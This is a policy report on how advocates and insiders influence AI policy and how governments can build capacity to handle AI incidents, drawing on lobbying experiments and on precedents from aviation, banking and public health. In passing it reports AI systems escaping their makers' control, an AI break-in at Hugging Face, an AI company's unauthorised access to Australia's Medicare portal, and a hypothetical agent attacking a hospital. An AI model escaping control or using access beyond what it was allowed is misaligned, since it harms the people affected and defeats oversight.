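### Employees who speak out

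People inside AI companies can influence policy too, because they know things that officials don't. In July 2026, senior figures from several companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. According to Insider, a Greek business news site, "Pacing the Frontier" said that society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Some signatories ran the companies in question, so the statement was more a request for someone to restrain all of them at once than a protest by employees.

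On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he couldn't profit from making its technology sound powerful.

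The Associated Press reported in November that Trump "made a series of policy changes" after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning. The article doesn't name the engineer, but the description fits Coxon. Trump signed the White House Accord three weeks after the resignation and announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after that.

This sequence doesn't prove that Coxon caused either. According to the same article, Trump asked companies to police themselves after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and those reports had begun in July. An election was also approaching, and AI had become unpopular. Coxon may have made the White House act sooner or made inaction look worse, but no official has publicly said so. He had also called for government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and the Accord provided neither.

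His effect on Senator Bernie Sanders is a little easier to see. The next day Sanders endorsed his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development, though the senator already favoured AI regulation. People can sometimes influence policy without a large audience. Insiders sometimes fail to, as in September 2024, when more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 and he vetoed it three weeks later.

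### Whether outsiders have too much influence

Officials may have few independent sources of advice. This is a more useful complaint about the influence of organizations like Coefficient Giving, Andreessen Horowitz and the Ford Foundation than that nobody elected the people who run them, which is true of every lobby. In 2023 Horizon, CSET, RAND and GovAI all received money from Open Philanthropy. An official who consulted all four might have thought she was getting four separate opinions. This was a problem even if the four didn't coordinate, because a funder tends to support people who already find its concerns plausible.

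Defenders reply that expertise on extreme risks from AI was scarce and hardly anyone else was paying for it. They also say that research groups publish their arguments, so anyone can criticise them. This is a good defence of published papers, but it doesn't apply to private advice on a draft order. It applies even less to election spending, because both super PAC networks have an affiliated non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

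Civil-rights groups often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Officials have limited time, though, so focusing on one set of risks can still leave them less time for others, and the Bletchley summit did spend most of its time on one set.

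The AI safety community also has close ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and now works there. Sacks has accused Anthropic of frightening people into supporting regulation that would help it against smaller rivals. SB 53 doesn't fit that accusation well, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which includes Anthropic but not start-ups. But Anthropic would still benefit from any law that made its existing safety practices compulsory for competitors that had spent less on them.

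AI safety groups often say that their opponents are much richer. That is true of the donors' total spending, but no longer of the two super PAC networks, since Public First reported spending more than Leading the Future in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election, mainly to Republicans. In April, when Sacks was still advising the White House, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that he also backed a group that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help.

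Civil-rights and labour groups have no election network of comparable size devoted to AI. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, he said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), but he didn't mention unions.

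## What experiments show about persuading officials

California passed SB 53 after AI safety groups sponsored it, but nobody knows what the state would have done without them. Histories of campaigns also tend to exaggerate outsiders' influence, because people remember the campaigns that succeeded. If 100 groups each promoted a different proposal, and 10 of the proposals became law for reasons unrelated to the groups, 10 groups would still have a success to describe to their donors, and hardly anyone would write about the other 90.

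Groups also back ideas that are already gaining support and approach officials who already agree with them. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), which uses campaign contributions to estimate who lobbied whom in Congress, found that conservative groups were more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts. Someone who saw the meeting and then the vote might credit the lobbyist with a vote that the legislator would have cast anyway. Conversely, if a group spends most of its money on legislators who doubt its cause, the spending will look ineffective even if it changes some minds.

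In a field experiment, researchers avoid these problems by choosing at random which offices to contact. The offices that get a message should then be similar on average to those that don't, so the message is the most likely explanation for a large difference in what they do next. Experiments can answer specific questions about tactics, but *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review by the education campaign group 50CAN, acknowledges that they can't settle every argument about advocacy.

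### Emails about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what makes legislators pay attention to AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office got one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition software. Others contained neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control message contained only a description of the think tank and a link to its website.

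The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, registrations for an AI webinar, and attendance at it. Compared with the control message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and the researchers judged the two about equally effective. These are relative increases, so the absolute changes may be small. If 3% of offices had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would bring the figure to about 4%.

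In both parties, messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition. In Daniel Schiff's Twitter study, by contrast, only the public's economic arguments helped predict what politicians posted. Perhaps legislators are willing to read about an ethical problem in private before they are willing to take a public position on it.

Offices responded more in states that had not yet passed AI laws, and in legislatures with more staff and money. Schiff and Schiff (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024) point out that the second result means the legislatures that most need information are the hardest to reach.

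Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials in which researchers emailed fact sheets about Covid-19, police violence and domestic violence to legislators and their staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line most often helped the emails get attention, as did writing to people on the relevant committee. How common the problem was in the recipient's state made little difference.

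Getting officials' attention does not always win their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

### Meetings for donors

Donating money might get an official's attention more reliably than a good email does. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment from the summer of 2013, in which the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to meet with about a dozen local people who wanted to ban a chemical. All of them had donated to political campaigns. The group called them "local campaign donors" in its requests to a randomly chosen third of the offices and "local constituents" in its requests to the rest. The requests were otherwise the same.

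| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The chief of staff or the member | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The legislative director, deputy chief of staff or someone above them | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office granted a meeting, but a large effect on who attended. The percentages are based on small counts, since 12.5% is 8 of 64 offices and 2.4% is 3 of 127. Still, if the wording had no effect, a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The evidence about members themselves is weaker, because the gap found for them would appear by chance 7% of the time.

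The group requesting the meeting didn't say that the visitors had given to that member, so the offices may have been hoping for future donations. They may also have thought that a group which mentioned its donors must care more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman think large donors, who often know members personally, probably get at least as much for their money as these visitors did. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from both groups of offices. That is too few to show whether better meetings change policy.

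Donors don't get special treatment everywhere. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five American states and found no evidence that donors got better access. This may be because officials generally have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet.

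### A cheap policy in Brazil

Brazilian mayors can adopt some policies without anyone else's approval, so they are good subjects for an experiment on whether research changes what governments do. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors who attended their national association's 2016 convention. They randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session where an instructor presented evidence from earlier trials that sending taxpayers reminder letters works. About 38% of those invited came.

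Researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points.

The researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, because the mayors who chose to attend may already have been keener on raising taxes. They then adjusted for the share who attended. An increase of 10.3 points among the 38% who came is equivalent to about 4 points across all invited mayors. The standard error of the 10.3-point estimate is 5.3 points, so the true effect for those who attended could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points.

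Some mayors may have acted because they learned that such letters exist, in which case a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. But a separate experiment by Hjort and colleagues with 764 municipal officials suggests that evidence does matter. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Most changed their beliefs after seeing the results, though about a quarter did not.

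The officials were worse at judging how much weight to give a study. Under simple assumptions, a study with 10.9 times as many participants as another should get 10.9 times as much weight relative to a person's existing beliefs, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. If officials treat evidence about AI similarly, a careful evaluation of a model may influence them only slightly more than a flimsy one.

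The mayors' authority may also have helped. Employees of the American cities that dropped most of the letters they had tested wanted decision-makers to give the work more priority, whereas in Brazil the decision-makers themselves took part.

### Lobbying that changed nothing

Most people who try to influence AI policy have to persuade legislators, who can't act alone. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with real lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about bills or budget items, and the researchers checked whether this made them more likely to publicly support those measures.

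| Lobbyist | Method | Sign of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | Meetings | Co-sponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Emails | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Emails and letters | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The three experiments that counted tweets are weak tests, because hardly any legislator tweeted about these subjects with or without the information. The advocate's experiment is a better test. He was a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. Adjusted for which bills he discussed, the estimated effect was a fall of 1.2 points (standard error 2.1), so an increase of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

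When one of the legislature's own staffers gave the same information to other legislators, they co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. But by chance, the staffer had briefed more legislators on two bills that were already popular. Adjusting for this reduces the staffer's estimated effect from about 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero.

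An earlier experiment in the same legislature makes the staffer's influence more believable. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, each on 4 bills picked at random from 16. The briefings increased co-sponsorship by about 5 points. If insiders have this advantage, a technical fellow in a Senate office may be more persuasive than a visiting advocate, at least while colleagues see the fellow as one of their own.

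Lobbying can still work in other ways. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and co-authors in which lobbying legislators' aides increased public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the aide to dinner. They also point out that their own lobbyists arrived when the bills were mostly written. An outsider may have more influence by helping a sympathetic legislator draft a bill than by trying to win over other legislators once it is written.

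### Who wins in Washington

Researchers can't randomly assign a major law, so evidence about bigger decisions has to come from observation. The best-known study, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), used a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the US federal government, which avoids studying only famous campaigns. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for four years. The issues had 214 competing sides in total (Baumgartner, 2008, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*).

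About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner told the university research magazine Endeavors that the team was "all shocked" to find no correlation between money spent and which side won.

Money may still matter. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, reports that rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so the two sides were often more evenly matched than the individual groups. If each side raises more money whenever the other does, the totals will predict little about which side wins, but a side that stopped spending might still lose. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a few established groups tend to get the policies they want, even though total spending cancels out. The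 sample also leaves out problems that nobody could afford to lobby about. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that money at least buys a chance to take part, and that the issues of the poor were missing from the congressional agenda.

The stronger finding is that existing policy is hard to change. Its defenders often don't need to organise, because proposals to change it fail without their opposition. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, replies that a 40% success rate is excellent by Washington standards. But that figure doesn't measure the effect of lobbying, because some of those policies would have changed anyway. The institute also observes that even skilled lobbyists can't tell which stalled issue will advance next, which favours groups able to wait.

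### What carries over to AI

An effect measured on one kind of decision can't be converted into an effect on another. Clicking a link takes seconds, far less than a half-hour meeting. Reminder letters cost a municipality little, but a law on frontier AI usually needs 60 senators and a president's signature. Experiments also require many similar officials who can be randomly assigned to groups, so they provide little evidence about decisions that depend on a few people, such as the White House's controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

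With those limits, the results suggest that information influences officials most when the issue is new to them, the measure takes little money or effort, and nobody powerful objects. This is an educated guess, since none of these experiments varied all three conditions. The veterans' bills don't fit it well. Co-sponsoring a bill takes a legislator little effort, and hardly anyone else was lobbying on those bills, but the advocate still had no detectable effect. The messenger probably matters as well. Brazil's mayors heard about the letters at a meeting of their own association, whereas many officials in 2026 had reason to see both AI companies and AI safety groups as interested parties.

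By the end of 2026, AI was no longer new to most American legislators. States had passed many AI laws, and the Schiffs' results suggest that offices with such experience respond less. Narrower questions were still new, such as what to do about AI systems that help build their successors. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will also have new members and aides who have never worked on AI.

Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the proposal. Doubling CAISI's budget would be cheap, and nobody on the House Science Committee voted against it. Mandatory audits would cost companies more, and slowing AI development would cost them a great deal. Proposals like these also face wealthy opponents, including the donors to Leading the Future.

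Party politics may become another obstacle. Early AI policymaking had looked bipartisan, but later events made Schiff doubt that this would last, so he surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025). If support for AI rules comes to be seen as a Democratic position, a good briefing will persuade fewer Republicans.

A briefing could therefore plausibly win the CAISI bill a few more co-sponsors, especially if congressional staff gave it. For the FRONTIER Act, the evidence from the 98 lobbying issues is a better guide than the experiments, because the bill's opponents already know the arguments and can win by keeping things as they are.

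## Ways of adding capacity, and how to tell whether they work

Doubling CAISI's budget would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't require companies to report break-ins or give anyone the power to respond to them. Other proposals try to improve reporting and response, and most have precedents in fields such as aviation, banking and public health, where governments have had longer to find out what goes wrong.

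### Hiring schemes and tours of duty

A government that can't match companies' pay can ask engineers to work for it for a year or two. This mainly helps it understand AI and carry out decisions that need technical staff.

The Biden administration announced a surge in AI hiring in October 2023. A year later it had recruited about 250 AI specialists and planned to add more than 500 by September 2025, according to Lawfare. Many recent recruits were still on probation, and so much easier to fire, when the Trump administration began mass dismissals in February 2025 (Brookings, *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, 2026). Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who had helped hire the AI experts and who resigned 23 days into the new administration, estimated that about 10% of them, or roughly 25 people, remained in April 2025 (Bennett, *Trump Pushes Out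 AI Experts Hired By Biden*, 2025). Other former officials also told Bennett that most of the recruits had gone.

Administrative arrangements lasted better than staff did. The Office of Management and Budget under Trump kept the agencies' chief AI officer positions and inventories of AI uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

In December 2025 the federal personnel office launched the US Tech Force, which recruits mostly young technologists for up to two years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) reports salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000 and a target of 1,000 recruits by the end of March 2026. About 10 were at work in May, 60 in June and 500 in mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. If recruits kept arriving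 at the June-to-November pace, the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late. The government had lost more than 16,500 IT staff since Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. The 500 recruits equal about 3% of that loss.

The Tech Force was slow partly because it could skip only some of the usual steps. The Institute for Law and AI's *US Tech Force* explains that agencies could use a special authority to bypass the ordinary hiring process, which takes about 100 days. But security clearances usually take two to six months or more, and each agency had to find the salaries in its own budget. Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that human resources staff were also confused about how some of the usual hiring rules applied. An older programme, the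 Presidential Management Fellows, had similar trouble. The personnel office chose the finalists, but agencies decided whether to hire them and paid an $8,000 fee for each one. Over the programme's last ten years, about half of the finalists never got a federal job.

A full Tech Force of 1,000 people would cost $130 million to $195 million a year in salaries, at least 13 times CAISI's regular budget. The Tech Force mostly modernises old computer systems, and LawAI notes that testing frontier models isn't on the force's list of projects.

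Brookings objects that temporary staff can't replace permanent ones, because employees who dislike a project can wait until its engineers leave. Some Tech Force managers are on unpaid leave from technology companies and keep shares they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department approved this arrangement, but it gives these managers a financial interest in companies that may sell AI to the government.

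### Making companies report

Mandatory reporting helps a government notice problems. It places little extra burden on companies, since they investigate serious incidents anyway, but a badly written law can miss important incidents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, argues that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Under California's SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

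A cybersecurity law shows how long an incident-reporting requirement can take to start. In March 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the requirement couldn't begin until the responsible agency wrote detailed rules. The agency later postponed those rules from October 2025 to May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also give AI developers 72 hours to report incidents. Writing the definitions and deadlines into the law itself would avoid some of that delay, but the definitions would then be harder to update.

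Companies worried about penalties may report every trivial malfunction, leaving a small agency with more reports than it can read, or they may stop recording the near misses that would be most useful to know about. Aviation deals with the second problem by separating reporting from punishment. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI version could accept reports of near misses in confidence while requiring public reports of actual break-ins.

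### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

If an agency can't hire enough testers, it can license private auditors and require companies to use them. The companies pay most of the cost, and the agency needs only enough staff to license the auditors and check a sample of their work. The audits would help the agency understand AI systems and enforce its rules. But auditors who want more business may give companies the findings they want.

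The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution checked by private auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment covering 473 plants that Esther Duflo and three other economists conducted with the state's regulator. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%.

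For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random.

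Under the White House Accord, AI companies choose their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund would cost little more. But a second team can check whether a pollution reading is correct, while auditors of AI agents have no agreed test. Few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so there might also be only two or three to choose from.

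An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can see models before release. IFP wants CAISI to place staff in frontier companies, partly to learn about models that only employees use. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic showed that an outsider could reach a useful estimate this way, but also that the company could then redact most of the evidence. A government inspector would need a legal right to pass findings on.

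Regulators have long used this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally moves them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operators. Inspectors on site can still miss problems. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost about $6 billion on positions whose risks the bank had played down to its regulators.

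### Legal powers prepared in advance

A legislature can decide beforehand what the government may do in an emergency and what would trigger those powers. This speeds up decisions and costs very little until the government uses the powers.

Exercise Cygnus led British officials to draft a pandemic flu bill. When Covid arrived, ministers used the draft as a starting point, and the Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. But the draft didn't help ministers decide when to act, which is the purpose of a trigger.

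American banking law has had triggers since 1991, when Congress set capital thresholds with compulsory consequences. Regulators had kept failing savings banks open through the 1980s, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. Under the law, if a bank's tangible capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to close it or take it over within 90 days. The rule made regulators act, but many banks that failed after 2008 still caused heavy losses to the deposit insurance fund. GAO concluded in 2011 that capital was a poor early warning, because it often falls only after a bank has been in trouble for some time.

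AI triggers would have the same weakness if tests lag behind the models. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can complete tasks of length *L*. If it takes *t* months to act after a trigger, and capabilities double every *d* months, it should set the trigger at

*L* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

If the limit is 100 hours and the doubling time is four months, the trigger should be about 35 hours for a six-month delay and 12.5 hours for a one-year delay. Current measurements are too rough to apply such triggers. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so officials couldn't have said whether that model had crossed a 35-hour trigger.

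A trigger can also be too demanding. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money for poor countries in a pandemic. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them died in Congo, so the bonds paid nothing.

Many people worry more that a government would abuse emergency powers than that it would use them too late. The Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic in June 2026 suggest that refusing to write such powers into law doesn't prevent abuse, because officials may stretch an old law instead. A new law could at least require evidence, set an expiry date and allow a quick appeal.

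### Standing incident-response teams

When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board sends a team already on call. The Board can't regulate anyone, but by its own count, recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. A similar team for AI would help a government carry out a response and learn from it. Twenty engineers at the top of UK AISI's pay scale would cost about $3.5 million a year in salaries.

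The United States set up a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which officials modelled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. It began work in 2022. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the review board's members while they were investigating a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. Congress created the transport board by law, so a department can't dissolve it in the same way.

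A reserve of outside experts would be cheaper than a permanent team. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, proposes lining up experts whom the government could borrow quickly. The federal government already does this for urban search and rescue, where it can call on 28 teams made up largely of local firefighters. But many of the best AI engineers work for the companies whose systems might cause an incident. If an OpenAI agent attacked a hospital, employees of OpenAI or its competitors would not be ideal investigators. A reserve would need university researchers and other independent engineers who already have security clearances.

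### Pooling among smaller states

Most countries will never employ hundreds of people to test AI. If a testing programme costs $20 million a year, twenty countries could share it for $1 million each. Sharing mainly helps them notice and understand problems, although a large enough group of countries may also have some power over companies.

The European Medicines Agency shows how countries can pool expertise. Experts from national agencies lead its reviews of new drugs, and one approval then covers the whole European Union, so a small country like Estonia doesn't need to examine every cancer drug itself. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the agency's work.

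Pooling can also work in an emergency. In early February 2020, only two African countries could test for the new coronavirus. Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, trained laboratory staff from across the continent, and by the end of March more than 40 countries could test for it.

Pooling AI expertise would be harder for poorer countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe shortages of computing power and specialists, many of whom move abroad. The African Union's 55 members adopted a common AI strategy in 2024, but it is non-binding. A drug company needs the European agency's approval before it can sell across Europe, whereas an AI company could ignore a regional testing body that did not control access to a market it wanted. Small states therefore gain much less influence from pooling if they share only engineers and keep separate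 rules.

### Radical optionality and other combined plans

Several research groups have combined these proposals. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the ability to regulate transformative AI while regulating it very little now. They suggest reporting rules, whistleblower protections, information sharing between allied governments, model testing, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly.

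Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks.
- Nobody yet knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance.
- Building the institutions takes so long that waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

The last assumption matters most. If an agency takes two years to build, a government can safely wait for clear evidence of danger that comes three years before the harm, but not for evidence that comes only six months before. People who expect slow progress and plenty of warning can therefore reasonably reject the plan.

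Winter and Bullock say that the burden on companies would be negligible and that the cost would fall on taxpayers. This is plausible for whistleblower protection, but less so for mandatory tests before release, which could delay a product by weeks. They also argue that if the stakes are as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. This argument would justify many expensive rules as well as cheap preparation, so it doesn't by itself favour their plan over stricter ones.

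Suppose new capacity costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in total. If there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, and a prepared government could prevent a fifth of the damage, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.2 × $100 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the cost. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how preparation can be worth paying for even if disaster is unlikely. Rules that cost the economy $20 billion would need an expected saving 20 times as large to break even.

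CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) organises similar ideas around three capacities. Situational awareness means detecting and understanding new AI risks. Agile policymaking means changing rules quickly, with contingency plans ready. Incident response means containing damage when something goes wrong, and would require regular exercises with companies. The plan also calls for preparing compulsory testing in case voluntary agreements fail.

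These capacities cover four of the five steps of a response fairly well, but they do less for the fifth, attention. CNAS recommends a working group led by White House offices and regular reports to Congress. Those would help only if senior officials had time for them. Britain had a pandemic readiness board in 2018, but it then didn't meet for a year.

IFP published its plan in 2026, mainly to prepare for AI that automates AI research. For state capacity, it recommends:

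- giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and, by its earlier estimate, 184 staff
- giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official
- making the Commerce Department the lead on frontier AI, while other agencies handle risks in their own fields
- having intelligence agencies collect more information on AI development in China and help American companies resist espionage

The $84 million is more than eight times CAISI's regular budget. It comes to about $457,000 per employee, which would also have to cover computing. IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. But if the government relies on one expert agency, a president can do more damage by silencing it, as the administration partly did when it stopped CAISI from publishing in June. The plan would also let CAISI pay AI companies for safety research, which might make it awkward for CAISI to report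 that a safety team it funds has failed.

### Governments' own use of AI

A government might also add capacity by using AI in its own work. Vaintrob argues that American agencies are adopting AI more slowly than companies, and that this "adoption gap" will leave them outmatched. An agency whose staff read reports without AI can't easily supervise a company whose AI systems make thousands of decisions an hour.

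Even an agency whose tools stay one year behind a company's will fall further behind in absolute terms. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so when the agency's tools have a capability of 1, the company's have 8, a gap of 7. A year later the figures are 8 and 64, a gap of 56, although the ratio hasn't changed.

Slow adoption can also lead to hasty adoption later. If a crisis forces an agency to automate within weeks, it will have little time to test the software or train its staff. Vaintrob warns that careless adoption could make officials dependent on the companies they oversee, let whoever controls the software influence decisions, or put unreliable systems in charge of important work. Her remedies include better data systems, simpler purchasing, more technical staff, and plans for people to take over if an automated system fails.

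Critics reply that governments mostly lack the will to regulate AI, and that better software won't change this. They also worry that an agency will be reluctant to restrict a product it depends on. And they doubt that people concerned about AI risks would add much, since many others already work on making government more efficient. The first objection is strong for laws that companies oppose but weaker for testing requirements, because even a willing government has to be able to tell whether a company passed.

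The Pentagon spread chatbots quickly while its work on responsible AI stalled, so fast adoption didn't bring better oversight. In civilian agencies, the Department of Government Efficiency promoted AI in 2025 partly to reduce staff. Brookings argues that this made employees see AI as a threat to their jobs and gave them reasons to block it. A rushed programme can therefore slow adoption as well as make it riskier.

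### How to tell whether capacity exists

In October 2019, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how prepared they were for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference in February 2020. By the end of 2021, Covid had killed more than 800,000 Americans, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, had recorded about 50 deaths.

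Early studies found that the index predicted outcomes poorly. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared scores with reported deaths per million up to July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. Scores also barely predicted how soon countries detected their first case. Abbey and colleagues (2020) looked only at rich countries and also concluded that the index didn't predict their responses.

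Reported deaths are a misleading measure, however. If one country has 1,000 Covid deaths per million people and records them all, while another has 2,000 and records 400, the first will appear to have done worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid killed far more old people than young ones.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems by using excess deaths, the number above what is expected in normal years, and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. However, some of the researchers had helped build the index, and the result did not hold for excess-death estimates that relied more on reported deaths. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* found no clear link between preparedness scores and infections, but it did find fewer infections where people trusted their government and each other.

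The index probably measured something useful, but it was a poor guide to how any one country would do. It relied on public information, which often shows what a government has planned better than what it will do. Britain scored well even though it had not finished acting on most of the lessons from Cygnus. The index ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, a serious weakness, but high scores in other areas outweighed it in the total.

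AI readiness rankings have similar problems. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranked the United States first of 188 countries in its 2024 index, which mainly measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. A country can score well because it has large technology companies and good data, neither of which would help an official decide what to do about an escaped AI agent.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, comes closer to measuring emergency preparedness. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, though the results are not meant to be read as a ranking. Sixteen countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and seven for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. Because this assessment also relies on public information,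 it is better at showing where arrangements are missing than whether the existing ones work.

Unannounced exercises test capacity directly. In 2015 and 2016, New York City sent actors with symptoms of measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, to 49 hospital emergency departments. In 78% of the 95 visits, staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them. Staff typically took a minute and a half to provide the mask and eight and a half minutes to isolate the patient. They cleaned their hands in only 36% of cases, which a hospital would be unlikely to report in a questionnaire.

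Governments can also measure how quickly they respond to real events. Public health agencies increasingly use a set of three targets, known as 7-1-7, which allow seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the targets to 41 events in five countries and found that 27% met all three.

OpenAI's access to Australia's Medicare portal would have failed the first two tests, because the company took at least six weeks to discover it and at least ten more days to tell the government. An agency could publish how long discovery and notification took for every serious AI incident, so that outsiders could see whether those times were getting shorter.

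Serious incidents are rare, so most of the data would have to come from drills. An inspector could call an agency at two in the morning, describe a simulated attack by AI agents, and time how long the agency took to reach the developer, find someone with authority to act, and get a decision. Officials might learn to pass familiar drills, so the scenario would have to change each time. Someone outside the agency would have to run the drills and publish the findings, since a government that failed badly would be tempted to hide the results.
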